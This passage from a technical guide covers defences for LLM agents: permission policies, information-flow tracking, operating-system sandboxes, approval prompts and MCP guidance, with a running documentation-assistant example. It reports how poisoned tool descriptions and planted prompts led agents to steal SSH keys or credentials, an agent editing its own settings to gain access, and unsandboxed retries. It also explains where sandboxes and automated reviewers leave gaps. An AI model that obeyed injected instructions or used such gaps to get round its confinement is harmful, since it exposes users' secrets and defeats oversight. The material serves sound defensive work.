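A deployer can also control what the drafting model reads. In *ToolFence*, that model sees only the user's request and the controlling software's own tool schemas. The software then replaces several fields of the draft, including the type of operation and its effect, with values from a trusted list, so mislabelling a tool can't give the model more access. Having a person review the tool definitions would have a similar benefit in Progent, although the drafting model would still read any instruction the reviewer missed.

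### Tracking where information came from

Prompt Flow Integrity and SEAgent address tool calls that are harmless separately but not together. Both track information from one tool to the next and restrict what an agent can do with information from an untrusted source.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) splits the agent in two. A trusted agent plans the work and can use every tool, but it doesn't see untrusted text. When a tool returns such text, the software stores it and gives the trusted agent a placeholder, such as #DATA0. The trusted agent can pass the placeholder to another tool, and the software fills in the text just before that tool runs. If the task requires reading the text, an untrusted agent with few or no privileges reads it, and the trusted agent receives the answer as another placeholder.

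The system alerts the user when untrusted data is about to enter a privileged operation, or when the trusted agent is about to follow instructions in that data. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to look up how to install a program and then install it. The agent finds a fake page with a malicious installation script. The page doesn't need to address the agent directly, because the user has already asked it to follow the instructions it finds. The alert shows the user the source and content of the instructions before anything runs.

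Kim and colleagues tested this on a modified AgentDojo and on shell tasks from another benchmark, AgentBench. No attack succeeded with any of the four models they used. Without protection, attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded in 81.4 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks and all of the shell tasks. However, Kim and colleagues counted every attack that raised an alert as a failure, because the user might refuse, so a user who approved everything would have much less protection.

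Ji and colleagues built the access-control system SEAgent around their definition of privilege escalation. It keeps a single ordinary agent and gives every tool five labels: what it acts on; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; how private its results are; and whether those results are trustworthy. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of the information passing between the user, agents, tools and databases. Its rules forbid certain routes through the graph. For example, one rule blocks a sensitive write or command if unfiltered information from outside has already reached the agent.

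SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.1 per cent to zero. The rate was also zero on InjecAgent, where some attacks had worked on the unprotected agent about half the time or more. These results depend on correct labels, which a language model assigned and people then checked.

| | Progent | Prompt Flow Integrity | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The tool's name and arguments | Whether untrusted data reaches a privileged operation | The route information took between labelled tools |
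| If no rule or alert applies | Blocks the call | Lets the call proceed | Lets the call proceed |
| Attack success on AgentDojo | 39.9% to 1.0% | 81.4% to 0%, counting alerts as blocks | 39.1% to 0% |
| Assumption about tools | Definitions are trusted | Tools work correctly, and supply-chain attacks are out of scope | Tools come from a trusted source |

The AgentDojo figures aren't a ranking, because Kim and colleagues added their own attacks and counted the share of tasks that any attack affected. The added attacks partly explain their high baseline.

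The last row of the table matters most for tool poisoning. SEAgent's result of zero doesn't cover poisoned descriptions, and its design suggests that it would miss some of them. Its graph records tool results, database contents and messages between agents, but a tool description reaches the model by none of these routes. Suppose a poisoned description led the documentation assistant to read the SSH key and pass it to the date converter. None of SEAgent's published rules would match, since the one about private data covers only the email tool, and SEAgent allows whatever its rules don't mention. A deployer who anticipated this case could add a rule for it.

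Prompt Flow Integrity has a similar weakness. Its trusted agent must not receive untrusted text, but that agent's system prompt contains the list of tools, so a poisoned tool description would reach the agent with the most access.

### The cost of tight rules

Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can write the right rules in advance. The developer of an Android app knows what the app does and can declare the permissions it needs, but an agent has only a request in everyday language, often from someone who knows little about security. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on one issue in a software project. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. The right permissions change when the user then asks for a summary of the issue.

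A model could draft a new policy at that point, but its context may already contain untrusted text. Clearing the context first would be safer, though the agent would lose its record of what it had just done. Christodorescu and colleagues accept that Progent and similar systems can enforce a policy, but they consider producing one to be still an unsolved problem.

T_q, the minimal set of actions, is rarely known in advance, but rules can be useful without being exact. The documentation assistant's three rules allow more than its task requires but still block all three injected requests.

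Sharma and colleagues developed a way to measure how much unnecessary access a defence leaves open. Their tool, Ajar, asks the defence about calls that a task doesn't need, whether or not an agent ever proposed them. Each unnecessary call has a weight that depends on whether its effects are reversible and whom they touch. The weight is 1 for reading or drafting something of the user's own, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The score is

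leakage = (total weight of the unnecessary calls allowed) / (total weight of all the unnecessary calls tested)

Suppose Ajar tested the documentation assistant's rules with three unnecessary calls: reading a fourth project file (weight 1), overwriting faq.md (9) and emailing its contents to a stranger (27). The rules allow only the read, so the leakage is 1/37, or about 0.03. If the deployer had only removed run_command and the email tool, without setting rules on arguments, the assistant could also overwrite faq.md, and the leakage would be 10/37, or about 0.27. Both set-ups allow the four calls the task needs.

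The scale seems to give too little weight to access to protected files. Reading the SSH key would apparently have a weight of 1, the same as reading a harmless project file, although stealing the key could do far more damage.

Sharma and colleagues used Ajar to test five defences on AgentDojo, including Progent and the Auto mode of Claude Code. Tighter rules did not always block more useful work. Two of the defences had leakage scores within 0.009 of each other, yet the slightly tighter one had a task completion rate 37 percentage points higher. However, one defence was tight partly because it refused calls that its tasks were entitled to make. The scores also changed with the model that made the decisions, and even when the researchers asked the same questions again.

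The systems that track information have clearer drawbacks. With Kim and colleagues' system, the agent completed 61.9 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, down from 81.4 per cent, and 68.4 per cent of shell tasks, down from 89.5 per cent. It took 63 per cent longer on AgentDojo and about three times as long on the shell tasks. The system also raised an average of 1 to 1.5 alerts per task. Most of the failures the researchers examined happened because the trusted agent misused its placeholders, so a better model might avoid many of them.

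SEAgent interfered less with ordinary tasks. Ji and colleagues tested it on 214 of them and found only two false alarms, both caused by a label that marked Wikipedia as untrusted. The agent's tool-call accuracy rose slightly on tasks with one tool or at least three, but fell from 79.3 to 71.3 per cent on tasks with two. With the component that carries information from one request to the next turned on, accuracy on two-tool tasks was only 50.0 per cent, against 74.4 per cent for the unprotected agent.

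A defence can block harmless tasks even when its permission rules allow them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that combines permission rules with a sandbox. The system refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1 per cent), but the rules refused none of them. The rules allowed writing in both the workspace and a temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed it only in the session's working directory, so some tasks passed the first check and failed the second. The system let through 7.7 per cent of attempts to get past its limits. Claude Opus 5, working without the system, permitted 89.8 per cent in a separate set of cases, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

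Deployers often avoid such refusals by granting broad access from the start. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes the usual choice as one between too much access and frequent interruptions. A simpler remedy for the refusals in the sandboxed system was to make the two layers agree. For the documentation assistant, the sandbox should let the assistant's processes read the project folder allowed by rule 1 and write the summary.md file allowed by rule 2.

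## Confining commands, files and installs with the operating system

A permission rule checks a call once, before it runs. If the rule allows run_command, the shell may start a script that starts other programs, and no rule checks what those programs do. An operating-system limit applies to the running programs themselves, so it holds whatever the model runs, even if an allowed command "does more than its name suggests", as Anthropic puts it in its guide to Claude Code's sandbox.

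Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague by email into running a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but one step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had no departure to detect, and Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have helped. The same limits apply to a poisoned tool description, although it reaches the model by another route.

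### Five limits, from weakest to strongest

| Limit | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account without administrator rights | The user's private files | Sharing the project folder between two accounts |
| Restricted folders | Reading or changing files outside a chosen list | Finding out which folders ordinary tools need |
| Process sandbox | Access to files and the network, for a command and everything it starts | Some tools stop working |
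| Container | Everything on the host that nobody has shared with it | Installing container software and maintaining an image |
| Virtual machine | The same, plus most attacks on the host's kernel | The most set-up work, and a whole system to start and maintain |

An agent with its own account no longer owns the user's SSH key, so the permission bits that previously didn't stop it now block its access to the key. The agent can still use the network and read /etc/passwd. The account shouldn't have administrator rights, because a command could use them to override the permission bits. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex's strongest Windows mode can combine dedicated low-privilege accounts with file permissions and firewall rules.

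Restricting access to folders gives finer control. For example, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Ordinary tools need system folders such as /usr/bin to run, so they break if the list of allowed folders leaves these out.

A process sandbox needs no second account and starts quickly. However, the confined command still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that opens files and starts programs for other programs. A flaw in the kernel could let the command escape the sandbox.

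A container has its own files, process list and network, and it can reach only the host folders that someone mounts, or attaches, to it. But it shares the host's kernel. A program called gVisor reduces the risk of sharing the kernel by handling most of the container's kernel requests itself.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host. Anthropic warns that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because they depend on the software that imitates the hardware. Virtual machines can also be fast. Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine system, starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory.

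Running a full virtual machine on people's own computers was harder. Cowork's whole agent originally ran inside one, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic says this change had little effect on security. Companies also complained that their monitoring software couldn't inspect activity inside the virtual machine.

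The ranking assumes sensible settings. A virtual machine with the user's whole home folder mounted protects the SSH key less well than a process sandbox that blocks reads of that key.

### How bubblewrap and Seatbelt confine a command

Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, a sandboxed command starts roughly like this:

1. The application starts bubblewrap and passes it the command and the limits.
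2. Bubblewrap asks the kernel for new namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one part of the system, such as the files or the network.
3. Bubblewrap attaches the whole disk to the new view as read-only, then attaches the working folder on top as writable. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, gives this as the arrangement in Codex.
4. The command runs in a network namespace with no connection to the outside.
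5. The kernel puts every process that the command starts in the same namespaces.

Suppose the documentation assistant runs a script that builds the project's website. The script starts npm, and npm starts a compiler. The disk is read-only for all three, so the kernel blocks any attempt to change a file in the user's home folder. It would also block the command that Trail of Bits hid in a tool description to reset permissions across the home folder.

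Linux sandboxes often add seccomp, which filters the requests a process can make to the kernel. Codex uses it by default. In Claude Code it is optional and blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Some of these sockets give access to powerful services. For example, a command that can reach Docker's socket can in effect control the host.

With Seatbelt, the application writes a profile and macOS checks each operation against it, without building a separate view of the disk. The simplified Codex profile that Vaughan prints begins by denying everything, then allows reading any file and writing in certain folders. Processes that the command starts inherit the profile.

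Anthropic also offers its sandbox as a separate program, the sandbox runtime, which blocks changes to certain sensitive files. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, macOS checks these blocks at every write, so they also cover files created during the session. On Linux, however, the runtime builds its list of blocked files at launch, so if the agent then downloads another project, the list doesn't cover that project's sensitive files.

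### Why file limits and network limits are both needed

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that limits on file access and limits on network access depend on each other. A command with open network access can send out any file it can read, including the SSH key. If file access is open instead, the command can gain network access by altering something that another program will later run without a sandbox, such as the shell's start-up file.

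For the same reason, some files inside the working folder have to stay read-only. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings files, shell start-up files and Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program runs automatically. Codex makes the .git and .codex folders read-only. Without these exceptions, a sandboxed command could give itself more access for the next session, much as the coding agent Amp once did by editing its own settings.

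Most agents need some network access, so sandboxes usually filter it instead of blocking it entirely. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed domains. Programs that don't use the proxy can't connect, which prevents the leak Christodorescu and colleagues reported, where ping could expose secrets through the hostnames it looked up.

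However, allowing a domain allows everything that anyone can do there. Cowork's filter had to allow Anthropic's service because the product can't run without it. An outside researcher showed how an attacker could use this permission. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was approved.

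Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The company says the virtual machine software, seccomp and gVisor were all dependable, and that the filter it had written itself failed.

Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it relies on the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to give an approved name and reach a different host. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic can prevent this, but someone has to install its certificate inside the sandbox and maintain it.

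### What Claude Code's sandbox leaves outside

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, but a user can turn it on with one command. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84 per cent in its own use. Shell commands can then write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The list of domains they are allowed to connect to starts empty.

Reading is much less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command can read nearly every file the user can, including credential files, and there is no built-in list of credentials to protect. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of the guide, gives a configuration that blocks reading anything in the home folder except the project folder. This would stop the documentation assistant's commands from printing the SSH key.

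The sandbox wouldn't stop the assistant from opening the key with a built-in file tool, because it covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead. Local MCP servers also run outside it, with the user's full access.

Tool poisoning can exploit this gap. In the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, the agent read a private key with a file tool and passed it to a malicious server as an argument. Neither step needs a shell command, so the sandbox would not block the same attack on Claude Code. It could be stopped only if the model refused to follow the injected instructions, a permission rule blocked a step, or a person denied approval.

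Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, Claude may retry it without them. The retry normally requires approval, but a permission rule that allows the command also allows the unsandboxed retry without a prompt. A user who allowed a download tool because they assumed the sandbox would contain it may therefore have allowed it to run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands unconfined by default.

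Someone who relies on the sandbox should therefore, at a minimum, turn it on, block reads outside the project, set allowUnsandboxedCommands to false so that Claude can't retry a command outside the sandbox, and set failIfUnavailable to true so that Claude Code won't start without the sandbox. They also need to check the list of excluded commands, which run with full access. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs.

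The user can also confine the file tools and local servers by running all of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine. The runtime is the easiest to set up, though it is still a research preview. The runtime has to let Claude Code write to its own configuration folder, so Anthropic advises blocking writes to the files there that could start unsandboxed programs in the next session.

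Putting everything inside one boundary still doesn't cut off a remote MCP server, because the network filter has to allow the server's address for its tools to work. A malicious server can then receive any file the agent can read. Against such a server, the boundary helps only by preventing the agent from reading valuable files.

A boundary cannot limit code that runs before the boundary takes effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of project files that triggered code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In one case, a project's settings file contained a command that Claude Code ran as soon as a developer opened the project. Claude Code now processes such files only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

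### How other coding agents compare

Codex's default limits are stricter in several respects:

| Default | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No | Yes, in the default permissions mode |
| What can commands read? | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| What can commands change? | The working folder and a temporary folder | The workspace and temporary folders |
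| Can commands use the network? | Only for approved domains | No |
| Does the sandbox cover built-in file tools? | No | Yes |
| Does the sandbox cover local MCP servers? | No | No, they have separate controls |

According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits cover the programs that Codex starts as well as its built-in file operations. If macOS can't enforce the chosen policy, Codex doesn't run the command. But if reading is left unrestricted, either agent could copy the SSH key into the model's context. OpenAI publishes a stricter profile that blocks reading anywhere on the disk except the workspace and a minimal set of system folders.

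By default, Cursor also lets its agent read files outside the workspace without approval. A single setting restricts reading to the workspace for both the agent's file tools and sandboxed commands. Cursor blocks network access for sandboxed commands until the user allows it.

GitHub Copilot users have to turn its sandbox on, and even then it allows outgoing network access by default, according to VS Code. Users can configure the sandbox to include local MCP servers, according to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. Copilot's built-in tools stay outside the sandbox, as they do in Claude Code.

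These defaults suit developers, whose tools read settings and libraries from all over the disk, but are much less suitable for an assistant that summarises three files. For someone worried about protected files, the most useful change in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor is probably to block reads outside the project.

### MCP's guidance on local servers

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes three ways an attacker can use a local MCP server without deceiving a model. The attacker can put a harmful start-up command in the application's configuration, hide malicious code in the server, or use a web page to reach a badly protected server the user left running.

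Under the guidance, applications that offer one-click installation of local servers must show the user the exact start-up command in full and identify it as potentially dangerous. They must get explicit approval before running it and let the user cancel.

Sandboxing is only a recommendation. Applications should run each server with minimal access to files and the network, and let the user grant more when necessary. They should also warn about commands that touch sensitive places such as SSH keys. Servers should communicate through a channel only the application can use, or require a token if they accept network connections.

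Approving the start-up command is a weak protection by itself. A command that fetches and runs a package looks much the same whether the package is legitimate or malicious, and it doesn't include the tool descriptions. A sandbox would limit the damage in either case, so it seems odd that the guidance requires the approval dialog but makes the sandbox optional.

Practical difficulties may explain this. Anthropic first ran Cowork's local MCP servers inside the virtual machine and later moved them out. They were harder to audit inside it and tended to break when it changed, and some had to work with databases or other programs on the host. Anthropic now treats local servers like any other software a user chooses to install, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

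A deployer can still confine a single server, because Anthropic's runtime can wrap any program. For example, the file server behind read_file needs to read the project folder but doesn't need the network. Wrapping mcp-remote would likewise have confined the commands that its flaw let JFrog run.

### Installing packages with less risk

An assistant that never needs new packages is safest with no way to install them. For agents that do need them, four precautions help, and each has a gap that another can partly fill.

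A disposable environment limits what a malicious package can reach and how long it survives. Docker offers a virtual machine in which an agent can install packages freely. The packages persist across restarts and disappear when the user removes the machine. But the project folder usually stays on the host, and many package managers put code there. If the user later runs the project in an ordinary terminal, that code runs with the user's full access. A delay like SANDWORM_MODE's two to four days could easily outlast the session that installed the package. The project's packages should therefore stay inside the environment, and someone should review any scripts the agent leaves in the shared project folder.

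Restricting package sources stops downloads from addresses that an attacker supplies. If the whole npm registry is allowed, the restriction does little against a malicious package on npm itself, such as function-color in Forever Security's case. A public registry also accepts uploads, so an attacker could use it to send out stolen data. A private registry that holds only reviewed packages is much stronger, but someone has to review every package and every update.

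A lock file pins the versions of a project's dependencies, much as MCP servers can be pinned. Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version was malicious from the start or if the agent can add a new package.

The fourth precaution is to switch off install scripts. npm has an option for this, and pip can refuse packages that it would have to build from source. Packages that need to compile a component then fail, and neither setting stops code that runs on import, as SANDWORM_MODE's did.

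Codex's cloud service installs the dependencies that the user specified during a set-up phase, when the environment has network access. Before the agent starts, the service removes any stored secrets and, by default, disconnects the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An injected instruction to install a package would then fail because the agent can't download anything. But if one of the specified dependencies were malicious, its install script would run while the network and the secrets were both available.

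### The documentation assistant in three set-ups

Suppose a poisoned description gets past every earlier check and the assistant follows it. Suppose also that no permission rule applies and run_command is available. All three tools run inside the same boundary, which in the ordinary set-up is just the user's account. In the write-restricted sandbox, the tools can read the whole disk but change only the project folder. The container holds the project folder and a basic Linux system, and runs without administrator rights. The sandbox and the container both block the network, except for a controlled connection to the model.

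| Injected request | Ordinary account | Write-restricted sandbox | Container with only the project folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read /etc/passwd | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds, but returns the container's own list of accounts |
| Read the user's SSH key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails, because the key isn't there |
| Run a system command | Runs with all the user's access | Runs, but can change only the project folder | Runs, but reaches only the project and the container's own files |
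| Install a package | Succeeds, and the package's code has all the user's access | Fails unless someone allows the download | Fails unless someone allows the download |

The write-restricted sandbox protects the system from changes but does little to keep secrets. Once the assistant has read the key, the key has been sent to the company that runs the model. No command can send it directly to the attacker, but a published summary could still reveal it. If someone allows the package download, the package's code can also read the key.

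The same package would find no key to read in the container. But if the agent also runs there, the container normally holds the credential the agent needs to call the model. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal Codex's credentials from a container in this way. A proxy outside the container can avoid this by adding the credential to each request, so the agent never holds it.

The project folder remains exposed in all three set-ups. A harmful command could delete faq.md, read a database password that a developer left there, or plant a script for the user to run later. For this task, the deployer could instead mount only the three files as read-only, plus an empty folder for the summary. The assistant could then do little more than make the four calls it needs. If the summary needed a fourth file, someone would have to decide whether to add it.

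## Deciding which actions a person must approve

Permission rules and sandboxes enforce limits that someone chose before the task began, even when the agent has a good reason to go past one. If usage.md refers to a glossary in another folder, the documentation assistant's rules block it from reading the glossary, just as they block it from reading the SSH key. The user can tell the two requests apart because they know what they asked for. An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse an action before it happens.

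Approval prompts are therefore most useful for exceptions. If the rules allow a call and the sandbox contains its effects, asking a person adds little. If the task could never need the call, blocking it is safer than asking, because the person may approve it by mistake.

### Choosing the actions

Five kinds of action are worth considering for a prompt, although the documentation assistant needs one for only the first:

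| Action | Why it matters | Documentation assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside the task's folder | The file may be a useful reference or a private key | Ask, one file at a time |
| Administrator rights | They override most of the other limits | Block |
| New software | Its code gets whatever access the agent's programs have | Block |
| A new network destination | Data can leave through it | Block |
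| A permanent rule change | It affects every later task | Block, and let the user edit the rules outside the agent |

A coding agent would need to ask about more of these actions, since installing packages is part of its job. It may also need to ask before taking harmful actions inside its permitted folder, such as deleting work that has no backup. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists further actions that deserve a check, including disabling logs and changing shared resources.

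By default, coding agents ask for approval mainly before making changes, so reading a protected file may not require it. Codex asks before editing outside the workspace but not before reading there. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, lets the built-in file-reading tools run without review. Neither would normally ask before opening the SSH key with a file tool.

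Even a well-chosen sandbox boundary can produce many approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted a user. *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the boundary when too many requests are mundane, for example by adding a scratch folder the agent often uses. It warns against broad exceptions, such as allowing every command that starts with "python", because a Python program can do almost anything.

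### What the MCP specification recommends

The July 2026 MCP specification says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. It also says applications should present confirmation prompts, ask before sensitive operations, and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them to the server.

In technical standards, "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a strong recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. An application that runs tools without asking anyone can therefore still comply. Model Context Protocol also lets each application design the interaction and decide which operations are sensitive. The July revision did not make this stricter, since Model Context Protocol (2025) has the same sentence about a human in the loop.

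The wording is firmer for one-click installation of local servers, which requires explicit approval. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), the proposal behind that rule, concedes that users may approve malicious commands despite the warnings.

A stricter general rule might not have achieved much. Many agents run unattended overnight, and an application can satisfy a requirement to ask for approval by showing prompts that nobody reads.

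### Approval rates and prompt fatigue

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. It repeated the figure in May and said that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) puts the approval rate at 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that the approvals were mistaken. If only one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 per cent of requests. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of the requests it received in internal use, but we can't tell from that rate alone how carefully it checked them.

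The rate also depends on which requests reach the user. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent, so 100 prompts would become

100 × (1 − 0.84) = 16

Suppose a user had refused 7 of the original 100. If the sandbox removed only prompts that the user would have approved, all 7 refusals would be among the remaining 16, and the approval rate would fall from 93 to about 56 per cent. If it removed prompts at random, about one refusal would remain and the rate would stay near 93 per cent. The user is equally careful in both cases. (The 93 and 84 per cent come from different groups of users, so this is only an illustration.)

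Anthropic tested how well people review approval prompts by showing a clearly dangerous command to 1,053 paid professional testers partway through what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

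This result calls for caution because the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and because Anthropic published the study while promoting an alternative to prompts. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Cutting 100 prompts to 16 would probably help, but most people still wouldn't review them reliably.

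Frequent prompts can also lead users to turn off the protection. As of June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command that began with "python".

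### What a useful prompt shows

Suppose the documentation assistant asks to read the glossary. The user could decide quickly from a prompt with this information:

| Part of the prompt | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Tool and exact path | read_file on /home/user/shared/glossary.md |
| Full arguments | The path, and nothing else |
| Reason | usage.md refers to this file for its definitions |
| Limit it would cross | Reading outside /home/user/project |
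| How long permission lasts | This one read |

The approval prompt should show a file's real location, after the application has followed any links. For a command, it should show the whole line, and for a call to a remote server, every value the application will send. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, the confirmation window left out the argument that contained the stolen key, so even a careful user couldn't have made a sound decision.

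The stated reason is harder to trust, because the model normally writes it and may have taken it from a poisoned description. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. A human reviewer needs some explanation, but the approval prompt should present it as the agent's account and keep it separate from facts the application can verify, such as the path.

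The duration matters as much as the action. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes approvals that last for one use, for the session or permanently, and the scope differs with the kind of request:

- Approval for a website covers only the exact host in the prompt, so it excludes subdomains.
- Approval for a command prefix such as "npm run build" also covers any arguments that follow it.
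- Approval for a folder can extend to the whole code repository that contains the file.
- Approval to read a file doesn't include approval to edit it.

Choosing "Always Allow" permanently changes the rules, though the user may think they are only answering one request. This is especially risky for a general command tool such as run_command. A safer default is to approve one action once. When a user overrides a refusal by Codex's automated reviewer, for example, the override covers one retry of that exact action.

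A deployer should also check what an approval setting does. In VS Code, setting a command to "false" makes the application ask for approval before running it but doesn't block it. In Copilot sessions, the software may approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks that setting.

### Labels supplied by the server

Applications often decide whether to ask by looking at a tool's annotations, the optional labels that an MCP server attaches to its tools. Four of them describe behaviour:

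| Label | What "true" means | Assumed if missing | What an application might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't change anything | False | Skip the prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something | True | Show a warning |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems | True | Check its output for untrusted content |

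The defaults are cautious, so an application that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. According to a March 2026 post by Model Context Protocol, applications most often use the labels to decide when to show a confirmation prompt.

The server's supplier writes the labels, and the protocol doesn't check them. A malicious supplier can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. An application that skips the approval prompt because of that label lets the supplier decide whether the user reviews the tool. *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, in the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript SDK documentation, therefore says that applications should never base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers.

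While MCP's developers were reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an application could use a label it couldn't trust. One answer is to let labels add approval prompts but never remove them. OpenAI does this in Codex for tools labelled destructive, which always require approval even if also labelled read-only. If the destructive label is wrong, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, which is much less harmful than an unreviewed deletion.

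Even an accurate label may not justify automatic approval. The read_file tool is read-only whether it opens install.md or the SSH key, but the danger depends on the path in each call and on whether another tool can send the contents out. An application should therefore combine labels from a trusted server with rules on arguments.

### A necessary check or a weak one?

The case for human approval is strongest when the decision depends on what the user wanted. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people engage more with a question about their work than with a single command, but it doesn't measure security, because some of the rejected plans were presumably safe but unhelpful.

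Which actions a person should approve also depends on what they can judge. Anthropic expects most Claude Code users to understand the commands they approve, because they are developers, but doesn't expect this of the office workers who use Cowork. Far fewer users of a documentation assistant could judge a long shell command than could judge whether the assistant should open a named file, as most could, which is another reason not to give it run_command.

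Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Experienced users do so roughly twice as often, according to Anthropic, but they also interrupt the agent more. Relying on interruptions may work when a long programming task gradually goes wrong, but it is a poor defence against theft, because an agent can read a key and send it away before anyone reacts.

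The case against relying on people is that a second model may catch more dangerous commands than they do. In an Anthropic test with planted dangerous commands, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. Auto mode has been the default for individual and team subscribers since August 2026.

But auto mode has missed more in other tests. In March, it let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Consent is the one thing an approval prompt can settle directly. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production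 systems.

Auto mode's protection against tool poisoning is also uncertain. It scans tool results for injected instructions, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention scanning tool descriptions. The reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so a poisoned description shouldn't be able to influence it directly. However, file reads skip the review, so the reviewing model might not have a chance to stop the theft of a key until the agent makes the call that sends it out.

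Automated and human review can also work together. In OpenAI's snapshot, the automated reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. A person who sees 3 questions instead of 720 is more likely to read them, though Trębacz and colleagues don't report how well people answer them. They also found that attackers could sometimes trick the automated reviewer into approving a command, so the user would never see a prompt.

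The documentation assistant is simple enough that it doesn't need a second model. It would need the user's approval only to read files outside the project folder, and its rules would block everything else. If the user approved reading the SSH key by mistake, the key would enter the model's context. With no command tool and no outside server connected, the assistant could then pass the key on only by writing it into summary.md.

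## Testing the limits and detecting a breach

The documentation assistant is supposed to read the project folder, write summary.md and ask before doing anything else. In practice, these limits depend on a path check, a sandbox profile and several settings, any of which may be wrong. The deployer can test them by deliberately making the forbidden calls, with harmless stand-ins for the secrets and the attacks.

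### Testing each limit with a harmless stand-in

The tester sends the call straight to the software that enforces the limit, so the result doesn't depend on the model. The test needs no deceptive wording to trick a model into making the call.

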